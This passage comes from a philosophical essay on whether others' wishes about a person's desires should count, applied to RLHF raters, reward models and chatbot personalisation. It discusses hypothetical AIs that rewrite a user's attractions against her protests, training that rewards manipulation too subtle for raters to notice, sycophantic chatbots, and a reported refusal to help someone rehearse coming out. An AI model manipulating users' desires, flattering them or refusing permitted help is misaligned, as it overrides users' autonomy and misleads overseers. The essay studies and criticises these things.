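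The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women such as Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for policy. To limit the paternalism of this view, she wants governments to ensure that people can do certain things, without making them do so.

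By that standard, Ana should be able to love a woman without losing her friends or her job, but nobody needs to make her want to. Ben could therefore accept everything Nussbaum says about adaptive preferences and still have reason to change only the town, not Ana's desires.

He also can't assume that adaptation always narrows people's desires. In a town full of his allies, a woman might come to want women for the same reason the fox stopped wanting grapes. Adaptation is also often sensible. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has fitted her desires to her options, and few people would want to talk her out of it. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are fully rational, and he separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. If Ana learned what had happened when she was fourteen, the old desire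 might return, or she might decide it no longer mattered to her.

### Upbringing, persuasion and manipulation

Feminist philosophers have long criticized the idea that a person's real self exists apart from everyone else. Many of them defend relational accounts of autonomy, in which people can govern themselves while depending on others, and partly because they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Annette Baier described people as "second persons" because each of us inherits a great deal from those who formed and cared for us. Parents, teachers and friends taught Ana to speak, to argue and to notice what she feels. Without them she would have hardly any views, and so no independent view of Ben's ideal.

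Some relational accounts go further and make social conditions part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that even a clear-thinking slave lacks autonomy because she has no real power over her life. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that such accounts give perverse results when people use them to set limits on paternalism. If oppression by definition deprives a woman of autonomy, then respect for her autonomy gives nobody a reason to refrain from overruling her. Ben could answer any autonomy-based objection to overruling Ana by showing that her town was oppressive enough.

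So Ana should not claim that nobody else caused her desires. She needs a way to tell the influences that leave a desire her own from those that don't. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes distinguishing them by whether the explanation of a desire has to stay hidden from the person who has it. In his example, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream, and the audience comes out wanting some. Each person thinks she wants ice cream because it is delicious. If she learned about the advertisements, she would either find a reason of her own for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the old explanation would no longer be complete.

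The fox's preference fails this test because he can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Most of the desires Ana got from her upbringing pass. She can know that she loves music because her mother sang to her and still love it just as much. Ben's arguments also pass if he makes them openly. But if he secretly paid her friends to praise bisexual people whenever she was in a good mood, any resulting desire would fail.

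But an AI could tell Ana exactly what it was about to do, then rewrite her attractions overnight despite her protests. She would fully understand where her new desires came from, yet this would be a worse intrusion than the advertisements. Colburn doesn't have to approve of the AI, because he claims only that freedom from hidden influence is necessary for deciding for oneself. Explaining what is wrong with the AI's action still requires a further test.

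### Endorsing a desire and accepting its history

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a test that depends only on the person as she is now. A desire is her own if, on reflection, she wholeheartedly identifies with it. Ana identifies with her attraction to men, so by this test it is hers, wherever it came from.

The problem with Frankfurt's test is that whoever installs a desire can also install the person's endorsement of it. Critics imagine a hypnotist who gives someone a new desire along with a sincere wish to have it. The test counts that desire as the person's own. An AI acting for Ben could also make Ana bisexual and proud of it, and her new desire would pass the test.

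A person's reflective wishes can also be the ones whose origin most needs explaining. Marilyn Friedman describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. Under the endorsement test, her wish to be obedient has the higher standing. Colburn thinks our intuitions favour the opposite, because we suspect that somebody brainwashed her into wanting to obey, while her dislike of washing the dishes seems to be her own.

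By John Christman's test, a desire belongs to a person if she didn't resist its development when she was paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been. This test works much better for the cases of the hypnotist and the AI. Ana would have resisted the overnight change if she had watched it happen, so the new desire isn't hers, however much she likes it now.

Paul Benson objected to Christman's test with the case of an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and her body. She has absorbed the norms behind this so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. Christman's test therefore counts her desires as her own, which many feminists find hard to accept.

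In later work, Christman asked whether the person would feel alienated from her desire if she reflected on its history. This protects Ana less well than his earlier wording, because an AI that can make her glad to be bisexual can also make her glad about how it happened. The earlier wording relies on her judgment while she can still object.

As with Yudkowsky's filter, the result depends on when we consult Ana. Asking her before her fifty years among Ben's friends would stop a gradual drift towards his ideal, but it would also block much of ordinary growing up, since many nineteen-year-olds would be appalled by the lives they are later content with.

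The process test is therefore better for judging what Ben or an AI does to an adult, provided she judges the change before it is complete. It does not settle how far ahead she should look.

### Being glad afterwards

Suppose the AI changes Ana, and a year later she thanks Ben. He might say her thanks settle the matter, since nobody can judge her life better than she can.

But an unchanged Ana would be just as glad that the AI had left her alone. So we can't use regret to tell which desires are right for her, as we could to tell which box was right for Fred. If the AI had instead granted her devout aunt's wish, Ana would be thanking the aunt. Her approval after any of these changes shows only that the change worked. Her reaction still matters, though, because misery afterwards would count heavily against what Ben did.

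Economists and philosophers have met the same problem in debates about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains how this test goes wrong when a choice changes what someone values. He imagines that he prefers to remain childless but knows that if he adopted a child, he would love the child and prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test even though he didn't want to be a parent until it led him to become one.

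Pettigrew shows that a person's approval both before and after a change isn't enough, although requiring both would protect Ana, who would refuse beforehand. In his second example, he values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value both much less, at 12 and 8, but will still prefer being a parent. He therefore approves of adopting both before and after, yet he would surely do better to remain childless and live with a slight regret, since he would still value his life at 120.

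His solution treats a person as a group of selves at different times, each with its own values. To assess a possible life, the person takes a weighted average of the values that the selves in that life give it. She should give every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, but she may give more to her present self.

Suppose Ana now values her present life at 10 and a bisexual life at 6, and a changed Ana would reverse these numbers. If she stays the same, her present and later selves both value her life at 10, so the average is 10. If the AI changes her and she gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, the average is

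3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 10 = 7.

Even if the changed Ana gives herself three-quarters of the weight, she gets only 9, because she still has to count the earlier self who didn't want this. So Pettigrew can explain how Ana could be sincerely glad of a change that wasn't worth making.

The protection fails if the change makes her much more enthusiastic. If her present self gets three-quarters of the weight, a bisexual life scores higher once the changed Ana values it above 22. Pettigrew accepts this kind of result. In his own example, he puts the child-free life at 12 and says that he values parenthood at 8 now but would value it at 128 later. The weighted average for parenthood is 38, so he concludes that the government may nudge him to adopt.

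Ana could give her bisexual self less weight because she doesn't recognize herself in that woman. At a weight of 1%, the changed Ana would have to value her life above 406. A nudge is unlikely to have that large an effect, but an AI that could make her as enthusiastic as it liked might. Many people also have no settled view about how much their future selves should count, so Ben could try to change Ana's weights and leave her attractions alone for now.

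Pettigrew's example of the unhappy parent shows that approval at both times isn't sufficient, but the earlier approval may still be necessary. A cautious rule could allow the change only if Ana wants it now and the weighted average also favours it, though this would block some changes that people would later welcome.

Krister Bykvist's view gives Ana's present opinion less importance. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), he considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't, so she will envy the other life either way. He argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it had you never led it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) describes a case closer to Ana's, in which moving from Oxford to Sweden makes an academic philosopher prefer life as a fiddler.

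On Bykvist's view, Ana's dislike of a bisexual life she never leads doesn't count, and neither does the pity a changed Ana would feel for the life she left. If we count only the years after the choice, each life scores 10, so neither is prudentially better. But Bykvist is asking what would be best for the person choosing. Even if the two lives would be equally good for Ana, it doesn't follow that Ben may pick one for her.

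### Children and future people

Nobody can ask a newborn what she wants to want. Her parents choose her language, her food, her bedtime stories and often her religion, and all of these affect her later desires. If they tried to avoid influencing her, she would barely learn to talk, and her desires would be no more her own. Neither test helps, because an infant can't reflect on a desire or resist its development. Somebody's wishes about what she will value have to play a part, and the dispute is over whose wishes and how much influence they should have.

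Joel Feinberg gave an influential answer in a 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future. A small child cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a spouse, but adults can violate them by closing off the choice before she is old enough to make it. Feinberg said that adults hold these rights in trust for her. He discussed the Amish parents whom the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972 to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Leaving school then would make it much harder for the children to become anything other than Amish farmers.

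Feinberg saw that his view seemed circular. To determine her own life, an adult needs a self, and other people helped to make that self. He replied that no single moment divides the child whom others shape from the adult who shapes herself. Even a small child has inclinations that her parents can notice and encourage, and her share in shaping herself grows from then on.

Critics such as Claudia Mills answer that no upbringing can keep every future open. A child who spends hours practising the violin has less time for football, and one who samples six religions never learns what it is like to grow up inside one. Counting options doesn't help much either, because some are worth far more than others and someone has to decide which. A more modest version of Feinberg's right would require parents to leave their child able to examine and give up what they taught her. Both religious and atheist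 parents can meet that standard, though some of each don't.

Deafness is a harder case for the idea. Many deaf people see being deaf as belonging to a community with its own language, and some parents have refused to give a deaf child cochlear implants, which provide partial access to sound. Feinberg's argument applies directly to these parents, because a child usually learns to use an implant best when very young, so waiting for his opinion may close the option. The parents can answer that he will have a full life in sign language and that choosing surgery also makes a decision for him.

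In 2002, newspapers reported on two deaf American women who had chosen a sperm donor from a family with generations of deafness because they hoped for a deaf child. The argument applies less well to this case. With another donor they would have had a different child, so nobody deprived their son of a hearing life he could otherwise have led.

Appealing to parents' later happiness would be no better. Pettigrew retells a case in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived three months later would be safe. If she goes ahead, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that later gladness is still a bad reason not to wait.

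Ben's wish may be easier to defend for future people than for Ana. Suppose an AI could influence the attractions of people not yet conceived, and Ben wished only that they be bisexual. No one would lose a desire she already had. Ben could also cite Feinberg, since someone who can fall in love with people of any sex seems to have a more open future. But the same reasoning would support giving children a longing for God, for chess and for the sea, in case they wanted to act on them later. A person with more desires also has more that can go unsatisfied. And Ana's aunt has wishes about future people too. Ben can use the open-future argument to try to persuade everyone else, but it doesn't entitle him to decide alone.

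### Whether attachment to present desires is only a bias

Ben might finally suggest that Ana wants to stay as she is merely because that is how she is. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. They cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service chose what they already had. Under 6% of each group chose what the other group had.

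Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test to detect the bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, they ask her whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Their main example is human intelligence. People who fear the effects of raising it rarely want to lower it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had exactly the right amount.

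Ana doesn't want to be attracted to more kinds of people, and presumably not to fewer either. She can say that attraction is more like height than like intelligence, which helps with nearly any aim. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since we would have to replace our clothes and doorways for little in return. If Ana were changed, she would lose, among other things, her boyfriend and the life they have built.

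Ana's better answer is that she is attached to her desires. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could then trade. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts, which needn't be irrational. They set such fondness aside because they are discussing whether a change would have good consequences overall, and a judge's own likings are irrelevant to that. But Ana's likings do matter to the question of whom she should love. Similarly, we wouldn't call Deborah biased for refusing to exchange her son for a healthier boy.

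Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and we offset it with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison fades, so people will become cleverer than they were before it. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that the enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

In a similar story about Ana, an illness starts to dull her attractions, a treatment permanently strengthens them, and when the illness passes she finds that she desires women as well as men. She might well decline to reverse the change. But by then she already desires women, so she would again be approving the change after the fact. The test works for intelligence because people can judge the results by aims that the enhancement leaves mostly in place, such as curing diseases. It works much less well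 when the change alters the standards Ana uses to judge it.

A deaf adult who declines to gain hearing can give the same answer as Ana, because her friendships, work and language have developed around being deaf. She can also apply the reversal test to hearing people by asking whether they would accept a new sense, such as the ability to feel magnetic fields. Some would gladly accept. Those who would rather not, and who would also hate to lose their hearing, have to justify preferring the senses they already have, just as she does. These arguments don't settle what parents should choose for a newborn, who has no such attachments yet.

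The same test applies to Ben. If scientists invented a kind of attraction that no human has ever felt, he would have to decide whether everyone, including him, should have it. If he would rather stay as he is, he can hardly dismiss Ana's reason for not wanting to change.

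## Outside preferences in AI systems trained on human feedback

Although nobody has built an AI that works out Ana's extrapolated volition, she can already ask a chatbot whether she should try dating women. Its answer depends partly on how other people judged answers to similar questions. If Ben was one of those people, his wish about whom Ana desires may have affected the answer she gets.

A chatbot can only talk to Ana, so Ben has less power over her than he would if the AI could rewrite her attractions. His judgment expresses a preference about which answer she gets, which Dworkin would call an external preference. If he favours an answer because it might change whom she desires, he is also acting on an outside preference.

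### From comparisons to a score

Most chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes in three steps. Developers show people, called raters, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

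As *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains, reward models score answers with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It builds on a method of ranking by paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, she is as likely to choose B as A, and if A's score is higher by 1, she chooses A about 73% of the time. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

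*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the theory of choice behind such formulas. The theory assumes that people usually pick what they value most but sometimes slip, more often when the options are close in value. This may fairly describe one person choosing for herself, but when developers fit a single set of scores to everyone's choices, a rater who disagrees with the majority looks just like one who made a mistake.

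Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she is attracted only to men and that a woman has asked her out. Answer A helps her decline kindly. Answer B encourages her to accept and see whether her attractions widen. The developer has 100 raters compare the two:

- 60 raters ask themselves what they would want to hear in Ana's place, and 54 of them prefer A.
- 40 raters share Ben's ideal and ask what someone like Ana ought to hear, and 8 of them prefer A.

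Of the 100 raters, 62 prefer A and 38 prefer B, so the reward model puts A ahead by ln(62/38), or about 0.49. A model fitted only to the raters who answered for themselves would put A ahead by about 2.20, and one fitted only to those who share Ben's ideal would put B ahead by about 1.39. The merged score matches neither group, and the developer would get the same score from 100 people who all answered for themselves and only mildly preferred A.

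If 40 raters had answered for themselves and 60 had shared Ben's ideal, with each group's percentages unchanged, A would have received 48 votes and B 52. Training would then push the chatbot towards B, although people answering for themselves would like B no better than before.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that comparisons also don't record how strongly anyone feels. In the simple sum, Ana's 50 units would outweigh 49 neighbours who each cared at a strength of 1, but as a rater she would lose to any two of them. She is also unlikely to be a rater, since far more people use chatbots than help train them.

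### What raters think they are judging

A rater might mark down answer A because she thinks it would annoy her, be bad for Ana, or be bad for society if everyone heard it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that comparisons give raters no way to separate their own preference from their view of the public good. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early system, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but it still reduced their judgments to a single score.

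*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that raters disagreed on 85.3% of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs that at least two people had rated. Some of this disagreement may arise because raters were judging on behalf of different people, but it's impossible to tell how much from the ratings alone. Explanations in raters' own words would help, and Community Alignment, a large dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents, includes them.

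There is indirect evidence that the reasons people give depend on what they are asked. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared the reasons that raters gave for judging particular answers with what people in another survey wrote about AI in general. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the raters' reasons and 11.5% of the general statements, and words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. Counting words is a crude method, and the two groups contained different people. But the gap is what we would expect if people think more about others when they consider AI in general than when they judge a single answer.

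Some raters may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common with complex questions about values, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine people's responses. This could help Ana, because many raters who chose B may never have thought about strangers' attractions and may just have found B friendlier. The reward model still counts them as if they shared Ben's ideal.

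A genuine preference can also rest on a mistake. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between people and chatbots. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These users resemble Fred, who asked for box A because he wrongly thought it held the diamond. RLHF trains on choices like Fred's and includes no step for working out what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

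### What people ask AI to do

In the main part of their study, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined what people want when they can answer in their own words. They used 1,500 responses from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, with representative samples from Britain and the United States. Each person imagined giving an AI a set of core principles and wrote two to five sentences about how it should behave.

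One researcher recorded which values each response mentioned and whether the person wanted them, rejected them or had mixed feelings. A second person independently coded a tenth of the responses, and a language model coded all of them. Agreement between the two human coders was moderate, at 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Respondents asked for truthfulness most often (49%), and no other value exceeded 23%. They disagreed about what the researchers called social order, the guardrails that make an AI refuse a request or add a warning. Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 106 wanted them, 38 opposed them and 18 had mixed feelings. Supporters mostly wanted to keep people safe, while opponents complained of censorship and watered-down answers. One respondent described an AI refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, though someone may have wanted that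 guardrail to protect people like them.

The survey had no question about whether people wanted guardrails for themselves or for others. Someone who wants an AI to avoid sexual topics may dislike reading about them, or may want to keep her neighbours from reading about them. The figures also don't measure the views of the public as a whole, because 89% of respondents didn't mention guardrails and the survey recorded only what first came to mind. But whichever default a developer chooses, some users will get an AI that follows other people's wishes over their own.

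Some responses contained clear outside preferences. One person wanted AI to always encourage people to care about others and about all life. Ben could make the same kind of request about bisexuality. A developer who welcomed the first request would need a reason to reject Ben's.

Some survey respondents also support Ana's side. The most disliked trait, rejected by 265 people, was being biased or trying to influence users. Some wanted neutral information, and others wanted people to make their own decisions. If they wanted this for everyone and not just for themselves, Dworkin's rule would exclude their support.

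### Judging for oneself and for the world

A 2016 study of self-driving cars by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar split. People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves they preferred cars that would protect their passengers at all costs. Asking people only which car was better would have missed this difference.

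OpenAI's dataset CoVal allows a similar comparison for chatbots. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, 1,012 people ranked four answers to each question twice, first by their own values and preferences, then by what would be best for the world overall.

One question was whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A weighed several considerations, B defended personal choice, C defended beef as part of people's heritage, and D said that everyone should stop. One rater ranked C first and D last by personal preference, but ranked D second and C last when ranking for the world. A reward model trained on this rater's answers would learn to score C above or below D, depending on which ranking the developer used.

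Most raters were more consistent. Of the 14 people who judged this question, eight gave the same ranking both times, and most of the others only made or broke ties. Consistent raters could still have preferences about other people. Several explained their personal rankings by saying that an AI shouldn't tell anyone what to eat. Raters were told to consider their personal values as well as their preferences, and someone's values can include views about how everybody should live. Ben could therefore give first place in both rankings to the answer that encourages Ana to date women, for the same reason each time.

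We also can't reliably use a rater's wishes for herself to predict what someone else wants. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes a British study that asked people whether they would accept more errors in exchange for faster AI decisions about welfare benefits. Benefit claimants and non-claimants also predicted each other's answers, and they mispredicted them even when paid for accuracy. So a rater who sincerely tries to judge on Ana's behalf may still misjudge what she wants.

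A rater's preferences for herself may not predict her preferences for other people. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment that didn't involve AI, found that people who took more risk for themselves than for another person outnumbered those who did the opposite. It found no systematic relationship between the risks people preferred for themselves and those they preferred for someone else. By contrast, Ambuehl and colleagues found that people tended to impose their own standard of patience on others. A developer would therefore have to ask raters about each kind of choice separately.

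AI systems can also confuse what a person wants with what the people around her expect. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested several models on the same everyday scenarios, framed both as questions about personal choice and as questions about social norms. The models did better on the questions about norms. Qwen, GPT and Llama gave more weight to culture than human respondents did, while OLMo gave far more weight to personal preference. A model that gives too much weight to culture might tell Ana what her town expects her to want, even if no rater had ever shared Ben's wish.

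### Asking raters a narrower question

One remedy is to tell raters whose interests to consider. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science students judged answers for an AI that would serve many kinds of people, not one tailored to themselves. For Ana's question, a developer might instead ask raters which answer would be better for her, regardless of what they think people should desire.

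This would filter out the moralistic Ben if he answered honestly, since he can dislike Ana's attractions and still admit that answer A would serve her better. The benevolent Ben would still get through, because he believes wider attractions would be good for her. He would choose B and sincerely report that he was thinking only of her welfare. The developer could ask him to judge by Ana's own standards, but then it would often be simpler to ask Ana.

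Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a larger change. They argue that developers should align an AI with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. They object that developers treat a rater's judgment about one norm, such as whether an answer is harmless, as if it were her overall preference. They also doubt that adding up stated preferences tracks people's welfare.

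Most people think a good assistant that is asked for help declining a date should help decline it. Ben would lose his vote on individual answers to Ana. But he has a stake in what assistants do, so he could argue during the negotiations that a good assistant should broaden people's horizons. If enough people agreed with him, his wish would again influence the answers, this time as part of the standard. Ana is better off under this arrangement mainly because Ben has to defend a general rule openly. He might hesitate to support a rule that would also let her devout aunt's friends use assistants to narrow people's horizons.

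Someone who distrusts the raters altogether could choose the principles herself. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) recommend aligning AI with explicit axioms instead of observed human behaviour. An axiom that an AI must not try to change what users desire would exclude Ben's wish no matter how many raters shared it. But it would also settle a disputed moral question for everyone, and Yudkowsky objected to writing rights into CEV from the start for the same reason.

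### Counting effects on other people

Excluding Ben's wish doesn't mean that an AI should ignore everyone except its user. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. In one example, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its operator wants, but greatly increases political polarization. This harms other people, an effect economists call an externality.

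Whether Ben's disappointment is an externality depends on how we read their definition. A socially aligned system takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. If Ana's desires don't affect Ben's life, his wish about them gives him no claim based on welfare. His distress might give him one, but then a bigot's distress at discovering what his neighbours believe might give the bigot one too. The definition also refers to the broader goals of society, and if most people want everyone to be bisexual, that could be one of those goals.

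Korinek and Balwit include affected people only to the extent that society considers this desirable, so a society could decide to count harms like polluted air and ignore mere disapproval. Ana would then be protected from Ben's wish, while anyone her chatbot helped her defraud would still have a complaint. Her protection would depend on society making that choice.

### Voting rules for AI

Developers might be able to protect Ana by combining the same judgments differently, but giving rights to both Ana and Ben means giving up something else, such as always following unanimous preferences. This follows from Sen's theorem, which *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies to RLHF.

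A chatbot can give Ana and Ben different answers, so each of them could be decisive over the advice they receive. As with their attractions, this would conflict with unanimity if each cared more about the other's advice than about their own. A developer who let their rights prevail in such cases may give up very little that most users want.

A voting rule that people can't manipulate is harder to find. Ben might give a terrible rating to every answer that accepts Ana's attractions, even answers he thinks are fairly good. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that any strategyproof method with *k* raters can, in the worst case, fall short of the best possible result by at least (*k* - 1)/*k*. That is 0.5 with two raters and 0.99 with a hundred, about what we would lose by pleasing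 one rater and disappointing all the others. Developers will probably have to tolerate some exaggeration.

Another approach records what people object to. CoVal's raters could mark answers as unacceptable, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of collective consent, treats these marks as disapproving votes. For the beef question, several raters rejected the answer that everyone should stop, because it left no room for personal choice. Similar marks could protect Ana from an answer that told her whom to desire. But Ben could also mark the answer that helps her decline as unacceptable, and the vote would count his objection to her advice the same as her own.

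In a third method, people write and rate criteria for a good answer. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), raters scored each criterion from -10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). These scores keep some information about the strength of preferences, which simple comparisons lose. Suppose Ana gives +10 to "do not encourage the user to change her attractions", and each of 99 others gives it -1. The average is -0.89, so the criterion counts against an answer that respects her wishes. With only nine others, the average would be +0.1, and the criterion would count in favor of that answer. On this scale, Ana's rating can count for at most ten times as much as a rating of -1, even if she cares fifty times as much as the person who gave it.

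Hitzig and colleagues released a full version of the criteria, which includes those that conflict, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question. They acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the raters. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage between one man and several wives, in rural Senegal. Some raters wanted the AI to answer only that, without moral commentary, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality, and the latter group's criterion made it into the core version. A good answer may well need that discussion. But we can tell from the core version only that raters approved of the criterion, not whether they wanted the information themselves or thought the person asking ought to hear it.

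### Personalisation within limits

If people want different things, a developer can give them different assistants. *PluriHarms* (2026), a test of how well AI systems predict people's judgments of harm, offers some evidence that this works. Matching a model to an individual rater consistently worked better than matching it to average ratings. Personalisation gives Ana an assistant that follows her wishes about her own desires and gives Ben one that follows his, and neither needs the other's permission.

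Personalisation must have limits, or Ana's stalker could get an assistant that helped him find her. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust an AI as they like as long as they don't violate certain community values or rules. Ben's wish then has no influence within the bounds but may affect where the community sets them. A community that agreed with him could prohibit advice affirming exclusive attraction. Farrell faced the same political battle over which matters to leave to individuals.

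OpenAI's approach combines shared defaults with personalisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared about 1,000 people's rankings of answers with an AI's rankings of the same answers. The AI followed OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and rejected or postponed others after an internal review.

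That review gives Ana some protection, because a majority of raters who shared Ben's ideal could only prompt a proposal, which staff could turn down. OpenAI noted that the study revealed individual preferences but did not necessarily account for wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. But the protection depends on the reviewers' judgment, and if they shared Ben's ideal, they might accept the proposal as a harmless improvement.

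OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that public feedback should help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how its behaviour develops. This is different from keeping each user in control of how an AI affects her. Cederborg's objection to CEV applies here on a smaller scale, because everyone else could have a great deal of control over Ana's assistant while she has almost none.

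According to Hitzig and colleagues, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec included principles against overstepping and against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. The principle about political views wouldn't obviously cover Ben's wish, though, because he wants to change whom Ana desires.

Written principles can also bring in the wishes of people outside the conversation. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model judges answers by a list of principles, which reduces the need for human comparisons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite one early principle that favoured the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience, whether or not the user belonged to that audience. This may be a reasonable courtesy, but a principle favouring the response least likely to offend people who share Ben's ideal would have the same form.

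### When the system can change what users want

So far, the disagreement has been about which answer Ana receives. If her conversations can also change what she desires, the system can fulfil Ben's wish. A developer needn't intend this. If raters share Ben's ideal and reward conversations in which users become more open to dating women, training will favour any kind of talk that produces that result, including pressure too subtle for a rater to notice in a single answer.

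The new desires can then appear in the next round of data. The 100 raters preferred answer A by 62 to 38. If months of conversation with the chatbot led 20 of the 60 who answered for themselves to adopt Ben's ideal, and they then chose as his supporters do, the next comparison would favour B by 52 to 48. The developer would think the chatbot had become better at giving people what they want, even though its answers had stayed the same and it had changed what people want.

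*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that this problem affects any method that treats people's preferences as fixed targets. It reviews evidence that preferences vary with age, mood and circumstances, and that people partly construct them while acting, talking and even answering questions about them. An AI that talks to someone every day is bound to influence their preferences somewhat. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to examine how preferences change over time, as well as whether the AI satisfies them at a given moment.

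Recent experiments suggest that ordinary approval ratings are a poor guide to whether an AI's influence is good for people. Stanford (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which chatbots often affirmed users who asked for advice about personal conflicts, even when the users had behaved harmfully. People who received this advice became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but they still preferred the agreeable AI.

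In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. Given the choice, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

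If a flattering assistant keeps telling Ben that he is right to want everyone to be bisexual, he may become surer of his wish and less able to see why Ana objects. Ana's own flattering assistant would tell her that her attractions are fine. Personalisation would then keep Ben's wish out of her conversations, but it would also strengthen that wish in him.

It could also make Ana easier to persuade. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk to assistants with different personalities and opinions. People preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them warmer, more trustworthy and more persuasive. An assistant trained on judgments like Ben's might therefore persuade Ana best by first agreeing with her about everything else. The experiment measured how persuasive people found the assistants,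 not whether an assistant could change anyone's attractions. Attractions may be much harder to change than opinions, but Ana's willingness to date women and her beliefs about her attractions may not be.

Kanwal and Tran propose that changes in people's values should be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed by those people on reflection, and should leave them more able to act under uncertainty. These standards would rule out a secret campaign to change Ana. Requiring only her endorsement wouldn't be enough, since the AI could also make her endorse the change. The standards still allow deliberate influence, such as a clinic helping someone stop smoking, and Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions regard some shaping of preferences as legitimate.

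A developer could guard against self-confirming ratings by judging each conversation by the standards Ana had when it began. Suppose she would initially have rated a conversation that widened her attractions 2 out of 10, but rates it 9 once it has changed her. Training on the later rating rewards the change, while training on the earlier one discourages it. Researchers would still have to ask carefully, because what people say they want in advance can differ from what they choose in conversation. Rodemann and colleagues cite a study that found such a difference between people's survey answers and their preferences while talking to language models.

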